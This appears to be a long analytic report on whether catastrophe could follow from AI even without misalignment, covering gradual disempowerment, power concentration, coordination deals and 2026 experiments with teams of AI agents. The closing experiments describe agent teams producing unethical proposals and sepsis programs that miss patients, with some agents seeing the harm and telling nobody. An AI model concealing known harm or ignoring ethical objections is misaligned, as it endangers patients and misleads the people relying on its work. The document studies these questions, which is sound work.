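Kulveit and colleagues compare culture to evolution. Some ideas and customs, such as recipes and currencies, spread because they help the people who adopt them, while others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Both kinds have needed human hosts, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create, spread and respond to ideas, an idea could flourish while destroying the people who believe it. Davidson considers this one of the paper's best points.

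A milder possibility is that human culture as a whole becomes livelier than ever but marginal, much like many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet these cultures have little influence on the states around them.

There is a small precedent for a cultural pattern spreading among AI models. After Microsoft's Sydney chatbot became famous in 2023, conversations with it spread online and entered the training data of later models. Users found that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. This did little harm, and people did most of the spreading.

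Davidson expects people to keep control of culture through their spending, because if they have nearly all the money, they decide what sells. Davidson also expects that people who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are flourishing.

Kulveit thinks this treats what people want as fixed, when culture largely determines it. He pointed to American political debate on Twitter, where anonymous accounts are influential although the people in India and Pakistan who run them have almost no economic power. He thinks these people even affect the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times as rich. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. This isn't very reassuring, because companies with human owners already compete to make the most clickable content for money.

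Another participant in the discussion noted that the French court before the Revolution read Voltaire although he attacked its privileges. It may have done so because nobody equally witty was available to flatter it. AI could make witty writing so easy to produce that people would no longer read their critics for it. Even if people who want humans to stay in charge funded only 1% of all content, their content might be about as engaging as the other 99%, and readers could choose the message they preferred.

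Under the standard reading of alignment, an aligned assistant wouldn't manipulate its own principal, but it could still manipulate strangers for its principal's benefit. Those strangers could ask honest assistants of their own to filter what they see, so the cultural step in the argument holds mainly if many people would rather not hear what an honest assistant would tell them. Davidson thinks this is possible but doubts it would go far enough to disempower everyone.

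### States that don't need their citizens

States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in treating this need as a major reason why governments became more responsive, and they think it partly explains public schooling and wider political rights. The need is weaker in "rentier states", which live mostly on income such as oil revenue. These states can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay little tax have less influence over them.

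*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends the comparison to companies and other powerful actors. Once their revenue comes from AI, they earn no return on educating people, employing them or supporting them between jobs, so they stop paying for these things, even if they don't dislike the people who lose out.

AI could also change how governments use force. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who come from the population and sometimes refuse orders. Automated forces would have no personal ties to protesters, and better surveillance could help governments stop protests before they began. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws, interpret them and carry them out. A government that insisted on human officials could fall behind its rivals.

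Davidson accepts most of this as a way that a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials could come to rule. But he can't see how those people would lose power too, since the presidents of the United States and China would still hold office, the heads of AI companies would still run their companies, and their AI, if aligned, would do what they asked.

### Institutions as principals

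Kulveit argues that people can keep formal power while losing real power. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs in the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects money in the king's name, but he no longer decides much about it.

One reader's objection weakens the example of the British kings a good deal. The reader argued that the kings lost power through force and the fear of it, rather than gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way knowing what had happened to those two and to Louis XVI. On this account, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender in the rest, which is much closer to the usual picture of misaligned AI.

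Kulveit's more important claim is that prime ministers and chief executives today often serve their institutions more than they control them. They get status and money, and in return mostly do what keeps the state powerful or the company growing, while sincerely believing that they are choosing freely. He expects a government's AI to serve the government in the same way. If it is aligned with the state in general, no human has much power, and officials approve whatever it proposes. If it is aligned with the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

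Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

If we define an institution's wishes as those of the people entitled to instruct its systems, an AI that defied a united government in the name of "the state" would be misaligned. The most dramatic version of Kulveit's scenario therefore falls outside this report's question, which assumes that no system is misaligned.

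People could also lose power in a less dramatic way, because governments usually divide authority. Suppose a country can take back some function from AI only if ten separate offices agree, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even if every office's AI obeyed it perfectly, the officials would probably still fail to use a power they hold jointly. Governments already get stuck like this, but at present the people who do the work can also refuse to continue.

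Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) that giving everyone a personal AI representative would help, but not enough. Companies and states would have representatives too, and could pay for better ones. Companies today rely on human brains, so a clever person can sometimes outwit them, but people would lose that advantage once companies relied on AI. A company's systems would also work towards one goal, while those of a million citizens would pursue many different ones. He concludes that people would still need a state committed to empowering them. He admits that nobody knows how much a gap in ability matters when AI systems bargain. His group tried to study this experimentally but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money.

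This is a good argument that ordinary people could lose influence to institutions, but it gives much less reason to think that the people who control those institutions would lose influence too.

### Would competition remove the leaders as well?

Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, offered a simple model of how people could lose power this way. Two teams of humans and AI compete, and whichever is more powerful at the end of the week survives. The humans in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans in team B ask for the same, but only if they stay in charge. Krueger predicts that team A will survive, but its humans will no longer be in power.

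On the standard reading, though, team A's humans lose power for good only if they have knowingly agreed to something they can't undo. Whether they would need to agree depends on how much power a team loses by keeping the option to undo it. Suppose team B keeps the option and loses 1% of its power each week relative to team A. If the stronger team destroys the weaker one after a week, team B is destroyed even though it has lost only 1%. If both survive, team B has about 59% of team A's power after a year and 0.5% after ten. But the weekly loss might shrink over time, much as the cost of human consumption did in Christiano's reply to Critch, and the teams could agree that both will keep the option.

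Davidson expects such agreements to be fairly easy because few people would need to make them, and honest AI could warn those people of what was coming. Krueger's side of the debate replied that cooperation creates gains with no obviously correct way to divide them. Leaders might also settle for being rich and powerful for a hundred years and let their AI do as it pleases afterwards, which only requires that they don't much care what happens then. Everyone involved has accurate information and consents, so this scenario passes the standard reading.

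Everyone could therefore lose power even with aligned AI, but only if the people with the most to lose handed it over irreversibly. Davidson thinks such scenarios are coherent but much less likely than rule by a few. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disagrees. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats humanity's loss of control as the baseline even if AI is aligned to its user and developer, and doubts that humans would survive it for long. Both estimates rest on judgement, but Davidson's seems better supported because he asks what each leader would do.

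### Feedback and resistance

If people lose power in one part of society, Kulveit and colleagues think the healthy parts could go wrong in the same direction just as easily as they could help. For example, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both laws and public attitudes for decades. Even when one part of society does help another, the problem may move somewhere else. If the state supports everyone who has lost their job, people can eat, but they depend on the government's payments and it no longer depends on their taxes. If the state protects them from harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what they read.

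Davidson wondered why the economy, culture and the state, which start out reasonably healthy, wouldn't keep each other that way. He suggested that the government could tax AI, give everyone a sum of money and require them to invest it and spend only the interest. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year, though they would still need the state to respect their property.

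Whether the losses keep growing or level off depends on how strongly economic and political influence are linked. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, and each point they lose in either the economy or politics makes them lose k points in the other. The total economic loss is then 10/(1 − k²), which is 13.3 points if k is 0.5 and 52.6 points if k is 0.9. At k = 1, the loss grows without limit. The paper gives good reasons to think that the links exist, but it doesn't estimate their strength.

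The links could also work the other way, because people who lose their jobs tend to get angry. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and depict a society that slides towards catastrophe while hardly anyone objects. Suppose that each point of lost economic influence leads people to organise and gain half a point in politics, and that each political point wins back half a point in the economy. The 10-point loss then shrinks to 8 points.

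He can point to many historical examples of resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters fought for rules on AI in 2023. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were. A single worldwide slide also seems unlikely to him because countries differ. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development.

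The criticism that the story is too smooth is fair, but it is less clear that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, so workers would have to win lasting protections before AI could replace most of them and the police. Differences between countries may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues worry, much as Critch did, that countries with stricter rules would fall behind the others.

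Resistance itself could also be dangerous. Jedlička expects that some of these conflicts could turn violent, within countries or between them. If a civil war over automation killed 100 million people while every AI system served its own side, that would also count towards the residual risk.

### Is it a loss if the AI decides better?

Davidson objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. He thinks people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake to withhold control from an aligned AI that was better in all these respects. He compares human oversight of such a system to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

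*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, takes a compatible view of individuals. Deferring to an AI doesn't in itself take away someone's power, but it does if it leads them to a distorted picture of reality, to value judgements that aren't really theirs, or to actions that don't fit their values. By this standard, a patient loses no power by letting a well-informed AI choose between two drugs, but may lose a great deal if the AI talks them out of wanting treatment.

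The philosopher Robert Sparrow takes the opposite side in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He uses Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, under which you are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in your choices without regard to your interests, even if they never use it. On this view, people would be unfree under a friendly AI that had such power, just as pets are unfree under kind owners. The philosopher Morgan Luck replies in Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* that less freedom needn't be bad if the right kind of agent reduces it, namely one that leaves us as much freedom as possible and keeps only enough power to interfere for good reasons.

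The test depends mainly on whether people could reverse their decision to delegate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. A country that lets AI run its hospitals and courts doesn't meet that definition if it could take them back, even if it rarely does. An AI that is aligned in the standard sense would hand over the electricity grid when asked. But people would have little practical ability to take the grid back if nobody alive knew how to run it and no one could learn in time to prevent a collapse.

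A permanent handover meets this report's definition of a catastrophe even if the AI governs well. Someone who agrees with Davidson could fairly object that a handover people chose with full information, and never regretted, isn't comparable to 100 million deaths. That objection is more convincing for the generation that made the choice than for its grandchildren, who couldn't reverse it.

### When only a few keep control

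Power concentration is harder to classify. If a few thousand people run the world, humans still control the future, so the outcome doesn't automatically meet the same definition of catastrophe. To count as one, it would have to be comparably bad for some other reason.

Concentrated control of obedient AI could be catastrophic partly because nothing would restrain the few people who had it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI could control humanity however they liked. One of Kulveit's co-authors observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, but those governments needed their citizens. Rulers who don't need anyone might let 100 million people die. Or they might keep everyone comfortable but shut them out of every important decision forever, which many people would consider comparably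 bad. Great inequality alone wouldn't be enough. Ten million shareholders would disagree with each other, and their children might lose their fortunes, so their power would be much less concentrated and lasting than that of ten officials whose AI will enforce their rules for good.

People can lose power this way without anyone seizing it. Companies automate their offices, voters enjoy cheaper services, and a finance minister cuts university budgets because graduates no longer bring in much revenue. None of them aims to harm anyone, so the narrow reading of misuse doesn't exclude any of this from the imagined world. The broad reading would exclude a minister who knew that the cuts would leave millions of people destitute and defenceless, but probably not a company that automated one office, for much the same reason that it was hard to apply to Grace's businessman Bob.

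The test excludes rulers who later use their AI to hurt people on purpose. The remaining rulers have nothing against everyone else but may see no reason to spend money on them or listen to them. A few generous owners could still prevent mass starvation without giving up any power. But political exclusion could last even if most owners were kind, because giving people a real vote would mean accepting that they might choose someone else to rule.

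## Would aligned AI advisers prevent these outcomes?

The boards, generals and presidents in all these scenarios have very capable AI that is trying to help them. If they are heading for disaster, you would expect the AI to warn them and help them find a way out. This is the main argument for thinking that the residual risk is small. Several people made parts of it while arguing with Critch about the Production Web or with Kulveit and his co-authors about gradual disempowerment. Put together, it has four premises:

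1. Aligned AI would foresee the catastrophe while people could still avoid it.
2. It would tell the people it serves.
3. They would ask for its advice and believe it.
4. It could help them strike a deal with their rivals that all sides would keep.

Christiano is arguing mainly for the second premise when he asks why an aligned chief executive wouldn't sit down with its board. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has mostly defended the third, and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy the fourth. Shulman comes closest to defending the whole argument.

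### A handful of governments

Shulman pointed out in 2021 that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Honest AI advisers would tell them that a war, or a haven for unregulated AI, could kill everyone, including their own leaders. A few governments could then force a slowdown, and they are far enough ahead of everyone else to bear large losses from it.

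Critics of this argument point to climate change, where governments have had clear scientific warnings for decades and still do too little. Shulman expects leaders to behave more as they do about nuclear war, because their own lives would be at stake. That is a good answer for dangers that would kill the leaders within a few years, but it is less convincing for a slow loss of power whose worst effects fall on people who aren't born yet.

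He concluded that aligning each AI reasonably well with its own user would eliminate most of the risk. His main exception is a world in which AI lets tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers can stop them.

### Would the warning come?

AI advisers are most likely to foresee dangers that are sudden and obvious, as Shulman argued about the Flash War. They could be much worse at foreseeing slow social change. Developers build what sells, and a system can learn from millions of completed deliveries but from the histories of very few civilisations, so it could be superb at running factories and mediocre at judging how thirty years of automation will change a society. This unevenness weakens the argument that if AI as capable as the best humans can't see a danger coming, humans can't either, and so there is little point in worrying about it. *Strategic awareness tools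 design sketches*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes tools that might help by letting people call up plausible accounts of where a decision might lead before they make it.

On the standard reading of alignment, an AI that sees its principal heading for disaster warns them, but it doesn't have to be as frank with anyone else. Kulveit imagined a citizen whose assistant confirms that people are gradually losing power and that only a massive reform of government would help. It then says it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because government-aligned systems oversee it, and offers mental health tips instead. Officials might get a franker answer from their own AI, but they may also have less reason to want the reform.

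### Byrnes's "Law of Conservation of Wisdom"

Greenblatt expects people to ask AI where different ways of running society would lead, and to reject any that would take away humanity's power. He is very sceptical that people with aligned AI would fail to ask. Byrnes partly agrees, reasoning that people don't want bad things to happen, so if an AI predicts one, they will ask what they can do about it, and the answer may include new ways to cooperate.

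But Byrnes also suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". If people lack wisdom, an AI that tries to satisfy their preferences won't supply it. Suppose a minister wants her country to be safe, but also wants to avoid controversy and keep her cherished beliefs about a rival country. The AI can't satisfy all these wishes. If it respects her refusal to discuss the subject, it is still following her preferences, even if she later dies in a war that the discussion might have prevented. Byrnes thinks Christiano sometimes wrongly treats a person's death or misery as proof that their AI was misaligned.

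The standard reading helps a little, because it requires an aligned AI to inform the minister honestly. But she doesn't have to listen, and even honest advice can sway her either way. If a treaty would make her country safer but poorer, her decision may depend on whether the AI emphasizes safety or money.

Developers could instead build AI that prioritizes what people would want after careful thought. Byrnes notes that people who aren't yet wise would have to choose to build and use it. A system designed to make them wiser also deliberately changes their minds, so it is less clear that they are still in control. Byrnes doesn't claim to have settled this.

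His objection is strongest when a danger is slow or disputed, or comes with immediate benefits. It applies less to a danger that would kill a president next month, since even an unwise president would want to avoid that.

### Half a treaty

Another participant replied to Byrnes that people who take good advice will keep their influence even as those who ignore it lose theirs. If only 1% of people listen, in this view, humans might lose 99% of their influence over the future, which is bad but still leaves some people in control. Those who listen could also help others get better at listening.

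Byrnes replied that solving some problems requires nearly everyone to make good decisions. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty to stop a race to the bottom on AI oversight, but the other half think this is stupid and stay out, the race continues. Similarly, at the start of a pandemic, half of a government's officials might ask their AI how to avoid outlawing tests for the new virus. If the other half ask how to follow the letter of the law without embarrassment, testing may stay illegal.

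He applied the same reasoning to Christiano's companies. Their AI executives could agree to avoid a disaster only if all the shareholders cared enough about the long term, or if all the executives were willing to overrule shareholders who didn't.

How much this matters depends on the number of parties and what they can do to those who refuse. If each party has an independent 90% chance of listening, two parties both listen 81% of the time, but thirty all listen only about 4% of the time. Shulman's few great powers are close to the two-party case, and they could force smaller states and companies to comply, though they can't force each other without risking the war they are trying to avoid.

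### No time for a meeting

Krueger doubts that organisations will be able to wait for human judgement. He argues that once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that takes hours or weeks to let people reach a thoughtful decision will lose to one that doesn't. He also expects leaders who worry about human control to lose power to leaders who care mainly about their own immediate survival.

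Greenblatt answered that an aligned AI could run the whole organisation without people approving every decision. Its owners would only need to ask the AI now and then whether they were about to lose control.

He also proposed changes to Krueger's model of two competing teams. Company A wants its AI to have power, while company B wants its own people to control as many resources as possible. Suppose the winner takes everything, and either company may start up to three months ahead, with every lead in that range equally likely. If both have aligned AI, B's AI can compete just as hard as A's and defer to B's people only about how to use the resources it wins, so B wins almost half the time. If B doesn't yet know how to align its AI, it spends a month on the problem, so it can win only if it starts more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. The alignment work succeeds half the time,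 so B's chance of winning with aligned AI is 1/6.

The people in the imagined world don't know that their AI is aligned. Krueger expects it to remain extremely costly to make sure a system is aligned, and he thinks people who skip the checks will win. If B spends a month checking a system that was aligned all along, its chance of winning falls from a half to a third. That would matter much less if the loser survived and kept most of what it had, and Greenblatt saw no reason to assume otherwise.

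### What would cooperation cost?

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks it is a good objection that an aligned AI would help its principal escape this kind of trap. He thinks the main question is how hard it is to coordinate. People might be fine if coordination is easy, but if it is hard, they might enter the trap knowingly.

Suppose two blocs each believe that an unrestrained race has a 20% chance of destroying everything they have. Each should be willing to give up as much as 20% of its wealth for an agreement that removes this risk completely. If there is a 25% chance that the agreement will collapse after they have paid, and that the race will then resume with the same danger, the most each should pay falls to about 16%. If slower growth and intrusive inspections would cost each bloc 30% of its wealth, an honest adviser who cared only about its own bloc's expected wealth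 would recommend the race, and both blocs would still face the 20% risk despite being well informed.

Shulman thinks the great powers can make large sacrifices, but this depends on who else slows down. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American AI models stay about seven months ahead of China's. If the United States slowed down alone, it could lose its lead within a year, so it would need China to slow down too. The two countries together could slow down for longer, but only until other countries caught up.

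In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Duvenaud said he wasn't certain that aligned AI representatives would fail. He said it depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined several local governments in an arms race, each with an AGI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might compete to be the first to commit to an uncompromising position. A government with a less sophisticated diplomat might also refuse to share power, fearing that a complicated agreement would eventually leave it with none.

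### Finding a deal and checking it

Some recent proposals would use AI to make agreements easier to reach. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI delegates that learn what each party wants and negotiate on its behalf. It also describes a neutral mediator that hears confidential information from both sides and suggests deals without revealing it. Even an ideal mediator would have to give up many good deals to ensure that honesty was always the best policy. Forethought also thinks that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiations would need.

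Kosoy's argument is about keeping deals as well as finding them. She thinks people could ask aligned but uncooperative AI to design cooperative AI, and that the uncooperative systems would also have a reason to become cooperative if they saw even a small chance that their peers would do the same. Research on programs that read each other's code gives this some support. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that such programs can cooperate fully even in a game they play only once, but that early versions were brittle because they required the two programs' code to match exactly.

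The earlier example of two racing companies (3 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 4 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one races) shows how this could work. A conditional cooperator holds back only if it can see that the other company is also a conditional cooperator. If it can always tell, it gets 3 against another conditional cooperator and 1 against a racer. An ordinary racer gets 1 against either, so a racer that becomes a conditional cooperator does better against conditional cooperators and no worse against racers.

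If racers have a 10% chance of passing as cooperators, and real cooperators always recognise each other, it is still worth cooperating conditionally when the other company is more than about 6% likely to do the same. But if the payoff from being cheated is −100 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 86%. Imperfect checks that are good enough for ordinary business can therefore be far too weak for a deal on which a country's survival depends.

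*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a related point about computer chips with built-in rules. If a state could win a decisive advantage by briefly breaking an agreement, others would need to do more than detect the breach. Chips that prevented it would make the agreement more stable.

Governments may refuse inspections to protect their secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether the parties can verify it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could let governments and companies show they are following the rules without exposing their secrets. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites,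 could make verification much harder.

An AI adviser that convinced both governments of a danger would also make verification easier to negotiate. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that states accepted international nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have considered too expensive or intrusive, because they strongly believed in the nuclear danger.

### Promises that bind

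Verification alone doesn't help the declining state, which fears what its rival will do once the rival is stronger. *Treaty-Following AI* develops the idea of AI agents that refuse orders to breach a designated treaty but otherwise obey their government. The agents might still find loopholes, and inspectors would need to confirm that a state hadn't replaced them with more obedient ones.

*Freeing Thucydides* goes further with an idea from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher: rival powers would give up their ability to fight and let AI enforce a permanent settlement. Their existing AI systems could train the enforcer together and keep it in joint custody. Leaders might trust the enforcer because AI would already be running their armies and economies, and they might accept the settlement because it would only need to be better than war or becoming hopelessly outgunned.

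The essay is openly speculative, and it accepts that one power might win a decisive advantage before anyone could build and verify such a system. A commenter raised the more basic objection that, as the stakes rise, governments may find the uncertainty intolerable and go to war. The argument therefore depends on AI improving coordination faster than it increases the danger, which nobody has yet shown.

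Some agreements would need less enforcement than this. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no rational state would want to develop superintelligence if it had even limited trust that others weren't developing it. A treaty would then mostly have to reassure states that their rivals were holding back. But governments with aligned AI have less to fear from their own systems, so some might want superintelligence even if their rivals did hold back.

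Better commitments can also make threats more dangerous, which is why *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make them "dual-use". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the classic example of a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel. This works if the other driver can still turn, but it is fatal if both drivers do it at once. Researchers are looking for commitments that are guaranteed not to leave any party worse off. Until states adopt commitments like these, a race to commit first could cause the disaster the advisers were meant to prevent.

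### An argument that needs no deal

Greenblatt has a second argument that doesn't depend on coordination. Directors, shareholders and presidents want to keep their power. With loyal AI, each of them can learn which changes would threaten that power and refuse to make them, whatever anyone else does. Greenblatt thinks such people would be too shrewd to give an organisation's AI a mission that no person could change, which is how AI might otherwise come to serve the institution itself rather than any person. Some humans would therefore stay in control, even if most people lost their jobs and influence.

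This is close to the assumption in Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) that if one group can use a strategy to gain influence over the long-term future, others with similar resources and aligned AI can use it too. People who start with 1% of the world's resources should then end up with roughly 1% of the influence. The name comes from an argument about games in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

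Christiano recognised that the assumption could fail in many ways. For example, people care about things other than their influence over the future. If an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends everything on gaining influence and humans spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence. Without misaligned AI, a small group of single-minded people could gain in the same way. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss, and a majority could recover some of it by taxing savers.

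Human bodies are also easier to attack than machines. Greenblatt accepts that people might need protection from engineered diseases and perhaps from extremely persuasive messages, and might have to spend some time in shelters. People who don't trust their AI's advice, or aren't legally allowed to make the same investments as others, can't copy a winning strategy even if they know about it.

A more serious problem is that some strategies work only for people who are willing to destroy everything. One critic gave the example of a game between two blocs, A and B, in which at most one can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual destruction at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and the other two outcomes at 0. A moves first and can surrender, wait or attack. An attack gives the attacker a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both. If A waits, B has the same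 three options, and if both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning.

If A waits, B will attack, because attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and waiting is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this. For A, surrendering is worth 2, attacking 1.8 and waiting 1.2, so A surrenders even though it has the same weapons as B and moves first. A could launch the same attack, but unlike B, it isn't willing to see everything destroyed rather than lose.

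Even if everyone keeps their share, the total may shrink. The same critic described two players who each own half of one galaxy and burn some of their half to compete for a second galaxy, which they divide in proportion to what each has burned. In equilibrium, both burn half of what they own and split the second galaxy evenly, so a quarter of the two galaxies is lost. Greenblatt suspects that real competition in space would waste much less. But in the example of a thousand polluting companies, the shared resource is the air, which could become unbreathable even if everyone kept an equal share of it.

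Greenblatt accepts that such an outcome is possible in principle, but he doubts that people would still fail to coordinate by the time industry was boiling the oceans. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, he also doubts that huge numbers of people would starve because their labour had lost its value. He estimates that feeding everyone costs only about 1% of world output, and this share would fall as the economy grew.

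However, he also thinks it is quite plausible that conflict during the transition to advanced AI would kill more than half of all people, even without misalignment. His argument from self-interest is a reason to expect that some humans will stay in charge, but they could do so even through a conflict that deadly, so it isn't a reason to expect that the remaining risk of catastrophe is small.

### When would the advisers be enough?

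Honest advice helps most when the person who receives it can fix the problem alone. For example, owners can change the instructions of a company that no longer serves them, and a president can refuse to give up control of the army. When several parties have to act together, the advisers also need to arrange a deal in which everyone who must consent gains more than they give up.

| Danger | What honest advice can achieve by itself | What else it takes |
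|---|---|---|
| A company stops serving its owners | The owners take back control | Little, if they can keep the proceeds without supervising every decision |
| Companies ruin the air | Each board learns that stopping alone won't save it | A rule that covers nearly all the companies |
| A declining state considers a preventive war | Its leaders learn what war would cost them | A promise that binds the rival after it becomes stronger |
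| Automated forces react to a false alarm | Each government learns how dangerous its threats are | A way for both sides to give up the threats safely |
| A few people gain lasting control | They learn how to stay in power | Concern for everyone else, or a check on their power |

The last case is different because the people in control have no collective problem to solve. Loyal advisers could make the outcome worse. Forethought warns that tools for confidential coordination could help AI companies collude or a small group plan a coup. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents that cooperate better may do so at the expense of outsiders, including people less able to use the technology. If the settlement in *Freeing Thucydides* came about while a few leaders held all the military power, those leaders could take everyone else's property and make the arrangement permanent.

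The argument succeeds if five conditions hold. Leaders must be able to see the danger coming, and it must threaten something they care about. They must be few enough to agree, or those who agree must be able to restrain the rest without starting a war. The deal must harm each side less than the danger it removes would. People outside the deal must have some power of their own or the goodwill of those inside it. Finally, AI must make promises easier to verify and enforce before it gives anyone a good enough reason to attack.

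## What do experiments with groups of AI agents show?

Researchers can't create a world without misaligned AI, because nobody knows how to make an AI system perfectly aligned. But they can put today's language models into groups and test the common assumption that a group of AI systems will behave well if each member does. Several teams tried this in 2026 with agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending messages or running code. The groups often did badly, for reasons that have quite different implications for the risk that would remain without misalignment or misuse.

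### When a team divides the work

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model working alone with a team of copies of the same model on twelve tasks. In ten, the AI acts as a consultancy and writes a business proposal. These tasks are based on cases in which American regulators accused companies of breaking the law. One client is a regional bank that wants more customers and higher profits, goals that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two, the AI writes software, either to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

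With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than lone agents at business and worse at ethics. Another AI model graded each proposal from 1 to 7 against the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, and lone agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of this gap arose because lone agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Among proposals that engaged with the client's request, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters also scored the lone agents' proposals higher, giving them 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams'.

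The agents' emails help explain this. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did them without considering ethics. Some agents with broader roles objected, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. An agent working alone saw the whole problem and always discussed the ethics.

The gap depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it nearly vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed as large as before in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap in the two OpenAI models they tested, but that isn't very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and teams of GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

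*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, looked for the cause by comparing a team, in which a manager divided a programming job among eight coders, with one coder who did the whole job. In the sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program is supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program can do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that meets the 95% target, brings the average to $1,445. The agents therefore have to choose between safety and cost.

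Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, caught a share of the sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a lone agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. But in the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a model will behave in a team from how it behaves alone, or even from how a team of its copies behaves on another task.

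The agents in the sepsis teams mostly kept to their assigned work. They were less likely than a lone agent to run the finished program on patient data, and less likely to fix it if they saw that it would miss people who needed treatment. Nine copies of Mythos Preview together tested the whole program less often than one copy did alone. An accumulation of small, independent lapses can't explain this, since nine agents should have had more chances to run the test than one.

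Across the five models, the lone agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than the teams' programs. The difference shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained much less of the difference in the news task.

Asking the agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety document for everyone. These changes brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a lone agent.

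Only part of this harm would still occur if no system were misaligned. An aligned coder who never runs the finished program may not know that it's dangerous. But a coder who sees that patients will die and tells nobody isn't aligned in the standard sense. The transcripts contain both kinds of behaviour. The nine agents also all worked for the same principal, so they had none of the conflicting interests that drive a price war or an arms race. Nobody can put someone in charge of safety for every company in the world, as a manager can for eight coders.

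### When agents serve different users

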